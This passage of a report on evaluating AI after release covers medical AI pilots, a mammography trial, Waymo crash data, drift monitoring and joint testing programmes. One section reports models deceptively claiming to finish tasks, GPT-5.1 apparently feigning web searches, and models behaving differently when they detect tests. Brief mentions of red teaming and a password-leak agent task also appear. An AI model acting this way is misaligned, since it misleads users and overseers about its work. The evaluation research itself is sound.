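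Epic then released a second version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 stays in four US health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. This is a large improvement, but results still varied a lot between institutions, and only a small share of alerts were correct. When a condition is rare, even a model with a high AUC can produce mostly false alerts. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, and a model flags 80 per cent of them but also 15 per cent of the others. It would produce 40 correct alerts and about 142 false ones.

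The same study notes that health systems commonly adopt such tools without checking them on their own patients. They may soon have less information about the tools, too. From 28 December 2026, a federal rule will no longer require certified health record systems to disclose how a predictive tool was built and how it performs, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026).

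### Staged release

In a staged release, people begin to depend on the system while someone reviews its work, and the review loosens as evidence accumulates. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a staged release in Utah of an AI from Nolla Health that prescribes acne treatments to adults. The system examines structured medical data and photographs of the face, and chooses from preapproved topical treatments. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient receives it. For the next 500, the system prescribes by itself and a physician reviews its decisions daily. After that, physicians check a sample every week.

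If the system made a serious error with one patient in ten, physicians would almost certainly see several such errors among the first 100 patients. But an error that affects one patient in 1,000 has only a 10 per cent chance of occurring among the first 100 patients and a 45 per cent chance among the first 600. Most of the evidence about rare errors will therefore come from the stage with the least review. Nolla reduces the danger mainly by limiting what the system can prescribe, since a wrong cream usually does less harm than a wrong heart drug.

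The company reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96 per cent of the system's recommendations. This is weaker evidence of reliability if the clinicians saw the recommendations before deciding, because automation bias could have raised the figure. Clinicians could give a better estimate by prescribing for some patients before seeing the system's choice.

An earlier Utah pilot shows how slowly such evidence can accumulate. In the pilot, an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions for 192 drugs. Physicians review its output for the first 250 patients in real time and for the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Over the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and physicians agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations (Fierce Healthcare's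 *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*). In later stages, the 9 per cent they disagreed with would have gone to patients without a physician's approval. The sample was small, and Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing, so the state has started an independent review.

About three months into that pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents and no disagreement between the AI and a physician that posed more than a "minor-to-moderate" risk. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most measurements of them for later stages.

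Utah's contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), lasts 12 months and is explicitly not an endorsement. Nolla may not use its terms of service to escape liability for harm. It can share data, without patients' identities, with outside auditors the state has vetted.

Utah is also drafting a law under which, according to Nonalgorithmic, "meaningful review" would require a clinician to evaluate each output for the specific patient before the patient receives it. Checking only a sample of outputs, or checking them afterwards, would not count. By that definition, Nolla's system works without meaningful review from its second stage onwards. The draft would allow such systems only under temporary agreements like Nolla's.

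### Randomised trials

Reviewers in a staged release can judge whether an output was reasonable, but they don't see what would have happened without the system. A randomised trial estimates this by randomly assigning people to the system or to the existing practice, so that any other differences between the two groups are due to chance.

The Swedish MASAI trial tested AI in breast cancer screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it assigned 53,043 women to screening with AI and 52,872 to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read every mammogram (The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*). In the AI group, software decided whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram and helped them find suspicious areas. Interim results showed that screening with AI required 44 per cent less reading work and found 29 per cent more cancers, according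 to ICT&amp;health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026).

Finding more cancers is not necessarily a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. The final results therefore concern interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings after a screening found nothing (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson et al., *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, 2026). There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group (HealthDay, *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate*, 2026).

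Several reports describe this as a 12 per cent reduction. The rates correspond to about 82 and 93 cancers, and a difference of 11 could easily be due to chance. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 35 per cent fewer interval cancers to 18 per cent more. The trial met its goal of showing that AI was not more than 20 per cent worse. A reduction in interval cancers remains quite possible, but the trial did not show one.

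There is stronger evidence that AI-supported screening finds a larger share of cancers. Its sensitivity was 80.5 per cent, compared with 73.8 per cent for standard screening, and a gap that large would arise by chance only about 3 per cent of the time. Both groups had a specificity of 98.5 per cent, epocrates reports, so AI-supported screening found the extra cancers without causing more false alarms. Together with the reduced workload, this makes a good case for adopting the procedure in programmes like Sweden's.

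The trial tested the software as part of the whole reading process, including how radiologists reacted to it, which neither a silent trial nor a benchmark can do. But it tested only one product in one country. The workload saving also depends on replacing double reading, so it would not apply in the United States, where one radiologist normally reads each mammogram. The final results came more than three years after the last woman entered the trial, and by then a supplier that updates its software every few months may no longer sell the version tested.

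### Comparing outcomes at scale

Some systems produce so many outcomes that a comparison without random assignment can be informative. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, publishes its crash rates beside those of human drivers. By September 2026 its cars had covered 271 million miles without a human driver, with 841 fewer injury crashes than people would have had over the same distance, as Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, reported. Waymo gives detailed rates for the first 220.6 million miles, up to March 2026:

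| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.71 | 3.91 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.30 | 1.68 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.23 | −94% |

The last row represents about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 50. Deaths alone are still too rare for a firm comparison.

The two columns come from different kinds of record. Operators of driverless cars must report even minor contact to the US road safety regulator. The human figures come from police reports, and police never hear about an estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for this. Without the adjustment, that rate would be 2.66 (3.91 × 0.68), and the reduction would be 73 per cent instead of 82. Waymo also leaves out motorways and gives more weight to human crash rates in the areas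 where its cars drive most. It could not adjust for the time of day, although crashes are more frequent late at night.

Critics object mainly to the comparison group. The human figures include drunk and distracted drivers, and ArenaEV's *Autonomous EVs outperform human drivers according to Waymo safety data* points out that they also include old cars without modern safety technology. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody publishes comparable crash and mileage data for groups such as taxi drivers. In a study with the insurer Swiss Re, it did compare its cars with people who drive the newest vehicles, and had 90 per cent fewer injury claims over 25.3 million miles.

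The right comparison group depends on the question. A city that wants fewer injuries should compare Waymo with the drivers it would replace. A sober, careful person who owns a new car and is deciding whether to take a robotaxi needs a comparison with similar drivers, who crash less than average. But the choice of group could explain the whole gap between Waymo and the average driver only if the group's injury crash rate were less than a fifth of the average, which seems unlikely.

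Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, made their own comparison by reading crash reports and judging which crashes were serious enough that a driver would normally have had to report them to the police. They counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles (IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*). That is 1.28 per million miles, 68 per cent lower than the 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026)). Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, objects that data on driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. The result depends on the researchers' judgement about each crash, but they would have had to miss about two out of every three reportable crashes for the driverless cars' true rate to equal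 that of human drivers.

An average can hide local problems. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singles out Austin as an exception, though Waymo's figures show 79 per cent fewer injury crashes there. The two results cover different kinds of crash, so both may be right. Waymo's results also vary by type of crash. Its cars had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48 per cent fewer front-to-rear collisions, which account for nearly half of their remaining injury crashes. The totals also combine many versions of the software, so they can't show whether a recent update made the cars worse.

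### Detecting drift before the outcomes arrive

Operators notice a crash at once, but a bank may wait a year or more to learn whether a borrower defaults. If the bank's model becomes inaccurate in January, it could make bad lending decisions until the following winter. The bank therefore needs earlier signs of distribution shift, often called drift in a running system.

The simplest sign is a change in the inputs. Banks often measure this with the population stability index, which sorts an input into ranges and adds up

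(*q* − *p*) × ln(*q* / *p*)

for each range, where *p* is its share of cases when the model was built and *q* its share now. In the earlier example, a credit bureau began to count missed payments over five years instead of one. Suppose the share of applicants with at least one missed payment rises from 20 to 40 per cent as a result. The index is 0.2 × ln(0.4/0.2) − 0.2 × ln(0.6/0.8) ≈ 0.20. By a common rule of thumb, anything above 0.1 deserves a look and anything above 0.25 is serious. The index doesn't reveal whether the bureau changed its feed or the applicants really changed, so someone has to ask.

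A bank can also use outcomes that arrive sooner, such as whether borrowers make their first payment on time. Or it can estimate accuracy from the model's average confidence, but *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (2024) points out that this works only while the model stays calibrated on the new cases.

### Feature attributions as a warning

Several commercial tools watch for changes in feature attributions. Amazon's, described in *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (2021), ranks the inputs by their SHAP values on the training data and again on live data, then compares the rankings. It adds up

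*a*(*f*) / log₂(*i* + 1)

over all inputs, where *a*(*f*) is an input's importance in training and *i* its current rank, and divides the total by what the original ranking would give. A result of 1 means that the order has not changed.

Suppose the importance of missed payments is 0.5, of debt 0.3 and of length of employment 0.2. If debt overtakes missed payments, the result is 0.716 / 0.789 = 0.91. This is above the alert level of 0.90 in Amazon's documentation, so no alert would be sent. When the credit bureau changes its feed, missed payments become even more important, but they were already ranked first, so the result stays at exactly 1. The tool therefore misses a fault that the simple check on inputs would catch.

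Attributions can also reveal changes that simple checks miss. The loan model with the penalty subtracts 0.3 from applicants who have both a low income and a high debt. Suppose 40 of every 100 applicants have a low income and 40 have a high debt, but the number with both rises from 10 to 35. Separate checks on income and debt would find nothing. The average SHAP values of both inputs would fall, because the penalty now applies to many more people. (The average score would fall too, so a bank that monitored scores would also notice.)

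There is little evidence that monitoring attributions works in practice. Carlos Mougan and colleagues showed on synthetic tabular data that it can work better than monitoring inputs. But *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* warns that attributions are unstable, which may make them unreliable on drifted data.

Monitoring attributions also has a limit that better software cannot remove, because attributions depend only on the model and its inputs. If a factory closes and people with the same incomes and debts as before become twice as likely to default, every attribution stays the same even though the model's predictions have become less accurate. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025), a doctoral thesis that develops such methods, acknowledges that measuring a loss of performance without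 outcomes requires further assumptions. Stable attributions are therefore poor evidence that the model still works, although a change in them is a good reason to investigate.

### Sampling and replaying real conversations

Developers of language models have enormous records of real use, but these seldom show whether an answer was right, so developers have another model grade a sample. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported an estimate of this kind for deception, such as a model claiming to have finished a task it had not done. In conversations representative of ChatGPT traffic, the rate was 4.8 per cent for OpenAI's earlier model o3 and 2.1 per cent for GPT-5's reasoning responses.

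Such figures depend on the grader's mistakes. Suppose a grader flags 200 of 10,000 conversations. People check the flagged ones and find 120 real failures. They also grade a separate sample by hand and find that the grader catches only three-quarters of real failures. The best estimate is then 120 / 0.75 = 160 failures, or 1.6 per cent, rather than the 2 per cent obtained by counting flags.

Before releasing a new model, a developer can also replay past conversations, deleting the old model's last answer and having the new model write another. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that this method had exposed GPT-5.1 sometimes using its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Few people would have thought to test for this behaviour. Real conversations also look less like tests, so a model is less likely to detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

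Replay works less well for agents. The software can't issue a real refund again to test a new agent, so it has to simulate the payment system, and the simulation may be wrong. Replayed conversations also include only what people asked the old model. Customers may give a more capable agent harder tasks, and it may fail at those in new ways.

Outsiders can replay conversations from public collections such as WildChat, which contains about a million exchanges that volunteers had with ChatGPT, but those volunteers may not be typical users. Outsiders can't confirm a developer's figures without access to its private records. A deployer can check more because it has its own records. If a bank reads 500 randomly chosen conversations from its assistant and finds ten failures, it can estimate a failure rate of 2 per cent, give or take about 1.2 percentage points, without relying on the supplier's figures.

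### Incident reports

Sampling will miss most failures that happen once in a million uses. Incident reports can reveal these failures because the people affected notice them. The faults that made Anthropic's Claude models worse in 2025 were discovered largely through complaints.

But a count of incidents can't show how often a system fails unless we also know how much it is used. The IIHS researchers identified 50 probably reportable crashes involving cars from Waymo's former rival Cruise and 10 involving cars from Zoox, but they could not calculate a rate for either company because only Waymo's mileage was available. A count may also rise because more people are using the system, or stay low because incidents go unreported.

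People can report only the failures they notice. If a radiologist and the software both miss a tumour, the radiologist may never connect the later diagnosis with the software. Boris Babic and colleagues (2025) examined the FDA's database of adverse events for about 950 medical devices that use AI, and concluded that the reporting system was insufficient for assessing whether the devices are safe and effective.

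### What the law requires after release

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime, following a written plan, to check that it still complies with the Act. The data may come from deployers, who must also monitor the system and tell the provider about risks. Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days, or within 10 if someone may have died because of the system. Serious incidents include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination by a credit model could qualify, but an ordinary mistaken refusal of credit would not. For credit scoring, these duties depend on the same postponed rules as the right to an explanation.

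In the United States, manufacturers of medical devices must report deaths and serious injuries to the FDA, usually within 30 days, but the agency does not generally require them to keep measuring how accurate an AI device is. In September 2025 it asked for public comment on how to do this measurement, including how to detect drift and what should trigger a response, but the request created no new duties. The FDA can also approve a manufacturer's plan for future changes in advance, which lets the manufacturer update a model without a new application each time and makes measurement after release more important.

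It is unclear whether the FDA's rules cover Utah's pilot. State agreements can't waive federal law, and the legal scholar Sara Gerke asked in ASCO AI in Oncology whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needed the FDA's permission.

Published evidence on systems after release is scarce, even for established products. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* found no such evidence for many of the eye-imaging systems it lists, including some that had done well in earlier studies with patients. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found many recommendations for monitoring clinical AI, but little direct evidence of how hospitals monitor their models, change them or take them out of use.

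## What have joint research and testing programmes contributed?

Evidence on AI systems after release is scarce partly because the firms that run the systems own the records. A bank won't hand its loan files to a rival, but its own tests may be too few to reveal rare failures. Suppose ten banks use the same version of an agent in similar ways, and each runs 300 trials without a failure. Each bank alone can rule out a failure rate above 1 per cent, but if they pool their results, they can rule out a rate above 0.1 per cent.

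Universities and authorities have their own reasons to take part. University researchers have new methods but rarely have an aircraft maker's data to test them on. The methods are also immature, and outside scrutiny improves them, as when readers found the mistake in the Princeton study's consistency formula. An aviation authority can't certify a neural network until it has agreed with manufacturers on what evidence would show that the network is safe.

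Some of these programmes are research consortia, in which firms and governments fund researchers for several years to develop methods and tools. Others are shared testing exercises, in which several organisations test existing systems, often to learn how to test them.

### DARPA's XAI programme

The Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) programme of DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, was the forerunner of the consortia. It ran from 2017 to 2021, according to XAITK, the website of the programme's public toolkit. Eleven teams developed explainable models, another studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory evaluated the work. About 12,700 people took part in user studies, according to slides by the programme's manager (Turek, in *Explainable AI (XAI)*).

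People preferred systems that explained their decisions, but they performed better with explanations only when the task was hard enough for help to matter. That agrees with the later maze experiments. Turek also reported that explanations helped more when the AI was wrong, which is harder to reconcile with the experiments in which explanations made people accept wrong answers. Differences between the tasks may explain this. DARPA had planned to test the teams on common problems but let them choose their own, so the studies can't easily be compared with one another.

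Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021) learned most from a failure. In *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, they describe training an agent to play Amidar, an Atari game in which the player covers a board while avoiding enemies. The agent regularly finished most or all of the first level and seemed to dodge enemies at the last moment. The team wanted explanations such as "it went west to avoid the enemy", which they could check by removing the enemy and seeing whether the agent still went west.

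When the team removed enemies or marked part of the board as already visited, the agent's score fell sharply, though the game was no harder. Its reactions made no sense, and the team spent a long time debugging the explanation software before suspecting the agent. It had memorised good moves for familiar situations. Druce and colleagues compare it to an actor who storms out of a room because the script says so and has no idea what to do in a different scene.

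This is a more basic link between robustness and explanation than clearer saliency maps. The explanation "it learned to go west here" was faithful to the agent's move, but it would not help anyone predict the next one. Training on varied versions of a game helped agents cope with new versions. In another game, after training on 10,000 variants, agents trained with one method coped with 90 per cent of new variants, and those trained with the Amidar agent's method coped with 80 per cent.

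In the team's final study, which had more encouraging results, experienced players of the strategy game StarCraft 2 chose when to hand some of their troops to an AI. Many badly misunderstood how it worked. Explanations shown with replays improved their understanding of when the AI would do well, and they scored better with it. A bank could use past cases to train loan officers in the same way, which may work better than showing an explanation beside every score.

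### DEEL and Confiance.ai

DEEL, short for Dependable and Explainable Learning, brings researchers together with engineers from aerospace, car and rail companies in France and Quebec. Its first phase, from 2018 to 2023, had 27 partners, 15 of them from industry, and a budget of €30 million. IRT Saint Exupéry, a research institute that helps manage the project, credits it with more than 80 publications, eight software libraries and over 100 deliveries to industrial partners.

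The libraries are the most useful result for outsiders, because six are open source and anyone can test them. One builds the 1-Lipschitz networks whose explanations Serrurier and colleagues measured. Another, Xplique, computes explanations, and a third, Puncc, computes conformal predictions. A DEEL working group also published a white paper in 2021 on the obstacles to certifying machine learning, including the difficulty of specifying what a trained network should do.

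In Quebec, the partners were Thales, CAE, Bombardier and Bell Helicopter. Their research problems included detecting whether a pilot is alert and predicting when an aircraft needs maintenance. *DEEL*, from IID, a data institute at Université Laval, reports 24 completed doctorates and says the next phase, from 2026 to 2031, aims to turn this work into "deployable solutions".

The French programme Confiance.ai (2021–2024) tried to cover the whole engineering process, from defining a system's purpose to monitoring it in use. Nearly fifty companies and research organisations took part, according to *Trustworthy AI*, an account by IRT SystemX, the institute that led the programme. They produced more than 130 guidelines and 50 tools and applied them to about a dozen industrial problems, such as automatic landing and the inspection of manufactured parts. A successor association, founded in Brussels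 in September 2025, maintains the guidelines and tools under open-source licences (European Trustworthy AI Association, *Empowering European Industry with Trustworthy AI engineering*, 2025).

The association also runs public competitions. In one, a large European carmaker supplied data on welds, and outsiders competed to build a system that checks weld quality. Over a few months and more than a thousand submissions, the score for trustworthiness rose from 30 to 85. Luck can't explain much of this rise, because if a thousand equally good entries had scores that varied randomly by about 2 points, the best would typically score about 6 points above the average.

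The meaning of a score of 85 is less clear, because the company sponsoring a competition chooses which qualities count. Suppose it gives accuracy a weight of 60 per cent, and robustness and calibration 20 per cent each. A system that scores 95 for accuracy, 95 for robustness and 30 for calibration gets 82 overall, although nobody should rely on its stated confidence.

### Pedestrian detection and the Dutch laboratories

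Germany's KI Absicherung concentrated on a single task, detecting pedestrians in camera images. Volkswagen led the project from 2019 to 2022, with other carmakers, suppliers and research institutes. The partners wanted a *safety argument*, a structured case that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They listed ways in which a neural network might fail, such as missing a person half hidden by a parked car. For each, they looked for ways to measure and reduce the problem, and for evidence that the reduction was enough.

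Much of the testing used computer-generated street scenes. Software can change the light around a pedestrian from daylight to dusk and keep everything else the same, so engineers can tell that the light caused a failure, which is rarely possible with real photographs. However, a safety argument that relies on artificial scenes also needs evidence that the network responds to them as it does to real streets. The project demonstrated how to build a safety argument, but it did not get a car approved. Researchers from the project published many of their methods in a 2022 open-access book, *Deep Neural Networks and Data for Automated Driving*.

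The Dutch programme ROBUST is broader. At its launch, the Netherlands AI Coalition described a ten-year plan for 17 laboratories shared by universities and companies, with a budget of more than €87 million, including €25 million from the national research council. The laboratories work on healthcare, logistics, media, food and energy, and planned to recruit 170 doctoral candidates in two rounds. The plan included testing findings inside companies, but it didn't specify a tool or dataset by which the programme could later be judged.

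Newer consortia also span several sectors. HaDEA's *EU-funded projects addressing the challenges of trustworthy AI* (2026) lists six projects, including FAITH, which plans to try one method of assessing trustworthiness in seven fields, from robotics to education.

### Singapore's pilot

Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot began in February 2025 and paired 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, the applications had to be live or about to go live. The tester had to be a different organisation from the builder or deployer, and it had to test the whole application as well as the model inside it.

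The participants found it hard to decide what to test. They rarely used standard benchmarks, except to check customer-facing applications for harmful content. Nobody had suitable test data ready, so people and AI systems had to write a mix of realistic, hostile and unusual requests for each application. A hospital's summarising tool and a bank's chatbot can fail in such different ways that a shared set of questions would reveal little about either.

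Testing only the final output was often not enough. If an assistant gives a customer the wrong fee, it may have retrieved an old price list, or retrieved the right list and misread it. The AI Verify Foundation therefore recommends checking the steps in between, and considers this necessary for agents. It also considers language models necessary as judges, because people can't read every output, but wants human experts to check the judges' work. Its representative explained in an interview carried by EDB, Singapore's economic development agency, that the technology "is not good enough for us to blindly trust".

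The pilot became a permanent scheme in July 2025. Each test lasts up to three months and ends with a published case study or report, according to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026).

### NIST's ARIA

In the United States, NIST used its ARIA pilot to compare ways of testing the same application. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, report that five organisations submitted seven applications. Each had to discuss television series without revealing the plot, plan meals around dietary restrictions, or give travel advice. The television task was a proxy for keeping private or dangerous information secret.

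NIST put the applications through three kinds of test. Model testing sends a fixed list of prompts, red teamers try to make the application break its rules, and field testers use it as ordinary customers would. Annotators then read the conversations, while the red teamers and field testers answer questionnaires. NIST (2025) combines the answers into risk scores from 0 to 10 and gives three examples:

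| Risk score | Travel advice | TV series | Meal planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

The columns come from different applications and tasks, so scores can be compared only within a column. In these examples, the overall score equals the highest of the three test scores, and each kind of test produced the highest score once. Field testing alone would have given the meal planner 2.80 instead of 6.30, and model testing alone would have given the travel adviser 0.72 instead of 2.88.

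Three examples can't establish which kind of test is best, and the fixed lists were very short. The meal planner's list had eight prompts, one of which asked for hamburgers and hot dogs, "the more raw, the better", so a few odd requests could have produced its high score.

The pilot also showed how hard the results can be to judge. In one set of 741 answers about whether an application had broken its rules, annotators chose "unable to determine" 111 times (15 per cent). In field tests of the meal planner, annotators' answers produced a higher risk score (3.56) than users' answers (2.03). The two groups answered different questions, but users might also overlook an ingredient that an annotator would catch.

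The organisers of a later public exercise recruited their red teamers from the pilot's 30 highest-scoring participants (*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, 2025). In September 2026, NIST published a manual for planning evaluations of this kind.

### Joint exercises by government institutes

Government AI institutes from several countries test models together through a network now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Their second exercise, listed by Japan AISI, tested language models in different languages. The third tested agents, and its organisers cared more about the method than the results. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the part on fraud and leaked information, which Singapore led. That part used 158 tasks in English and eight other languages. In one task, an agent had to post messages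 from a file, and one of the messages contained a password.

The institutes had too few public tests for agents, so they rewrote questions meant for chatbots as tasks. They changed "How can I do this" to "do this for me" and gave the agent simulated tools. In some existing tests, a language model made up the tools' responses. The institutes replaced those tools with hand-written ones that behave the same way every time, because otherwise a difference between French and Korean results might have come from the tools.

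Their scoring shows how much a "pass rate" depends on definitions. For vague or risky requests, an agent failed if it did something harmful, refused a harmless task or could not operate the tools, so a clumsy agent could get the same score as a dangerous one. The pass rate also depends on how evaluators count cases that nobody could classify. If 60 of 100 tasks pass, 30 fail and 10 are unclassifiable, the pass rate is 60 per cent by the published formula, but 67 per cent if the evaluators leave those ten out.

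The institutes used two language models as judges, up from one in the previous exercise, and compared the models' verdicts with human ones. But the people could see the models' verdicts while making their own. Automation bias may have led them to agree with the models too often, which would make the models look better than they were.

In 2026 the Singaporean and Korean institutes examined another source of error, the environment in which an agent is tested. They agreed on the main features of a test and how to score it, then built separate environments to see whether the findings changed. This check is useful because an institute repeating its own test would also repeat any mistake in the software.

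### Project Noor

Project Noor is meant to give bank supervisors their own tools for explaining the models that banks use. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) runs it from its Hong Kong innovation centre, with the Hong Kong Monetary Authority and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority. One version of the project description also names the Saudi Central Bank. The partners want a prototype that supervisors can use to check a model's transparency, fairness and robustness.

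With such a tool, a supervisor could repeat a SHAP calculation using a different reference case, which could reduce the advantage a bank gains from choosing its own explanation method. The supervisor would still need permission to query the bank's model and would have to justify its own choice of reference case.

It is too early to say whether Noor works. The BIS's *Project Noor* (2025), last updated on 18 August 2025, lists the project as ongoing and reports no findings. The partners planned to consult the banking industry over 12 months (Central Banking's *Supervisors to work with tech sector on AI transparency project*). According to the BIS, Noor will not set standards, and banks will remain responsible for explaining their models.

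### How much has reached practice?

The published summaries of DEEL and Confiance.ai name no certified product that relies on either programme's methods. DEEL's deliveries to its partners may have influenced real systems, but the number of deliveries doesn't show how the partners used them. Singapore's pilot came closest to practice because its applications were live or nearly live, but its summary doesn't give the number of deployers that changed or withdrew an application because of a test.

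*Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which Responsible Ai UK wrote with Confiance.ai's successor association, finds that general toolkits often fall short of what certification requires in high-stakes sectors. It acknowledges that bringing the methods of programmes like Confiance.ai into mainstream industry is a significant challenge, partly because assessments still require a lot of manual work.

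The association replies that engineering methods take time to mature. It compares AI with software in the late 1960s, when projects ran late and failed so often that NATO organised two conferences to define good practice. Methods improved over the following decades. This is a reasonable defence of programmes that ended only recently, but AI changes faster than software did then. Confiance.ai began before ChatGPT existed, and the association accepts that each new technique requires more research.

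The programmes publish more about methods than about products. ARIA's examples come from "Application A", "B" and "C", and the international exercise tested "Model A" and "Model B", so a bank can't use either to choose a supplier. The organisers could fairly reply that they never meant to rank products, and that companies would be less willing to submit systems if bad results became public. But without named results, the public has to take the quality of individual systems on trust. NIST planned to release anonymised conversations from ARIA (NIST's *ARIA Design Document*), which would let outsiders check the scoring.

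### Can the firms that pay also judge?

Companies that fund these programmes have an interest in the outcome. Thales took part in DEEL and helped lead the preparations for Confiance.ai's successor, an association that contributes to the standards European manufacturers will have to meet. The association says it hopes early agreement will lower the cost of compliance. A company in Thales's position may favour tests its products can pass, even unintentionally.

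The usual argument for involving companies is that they have the data and know how their systems fail. For example, no university could have supplied the carmaker's welds. Open tools also let a rival or an authority repeat a test and dispute the result. These are good reasons to let companies help develop methods, but not to let a company decide whether its own product passes.

Singapore requires an outside firm to do the testing, which addresses part of the problem. But the OECD reports that the testing firms also join the scheme to find customers. A firm that hopes for more work has a reason to be lenient. Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest, which is why many countries license and inspect them. Responsible AI UK notes that there are still no clear procedures for approving organisations that assess AI.

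NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* states that the ARIA testing exercise is not designed for oversight or certification, and Singapore's testing scheme doesn't grant regulatory approval. A deployer that cites participation in either as proof of safety would therefore be claiming more than the organisers do.
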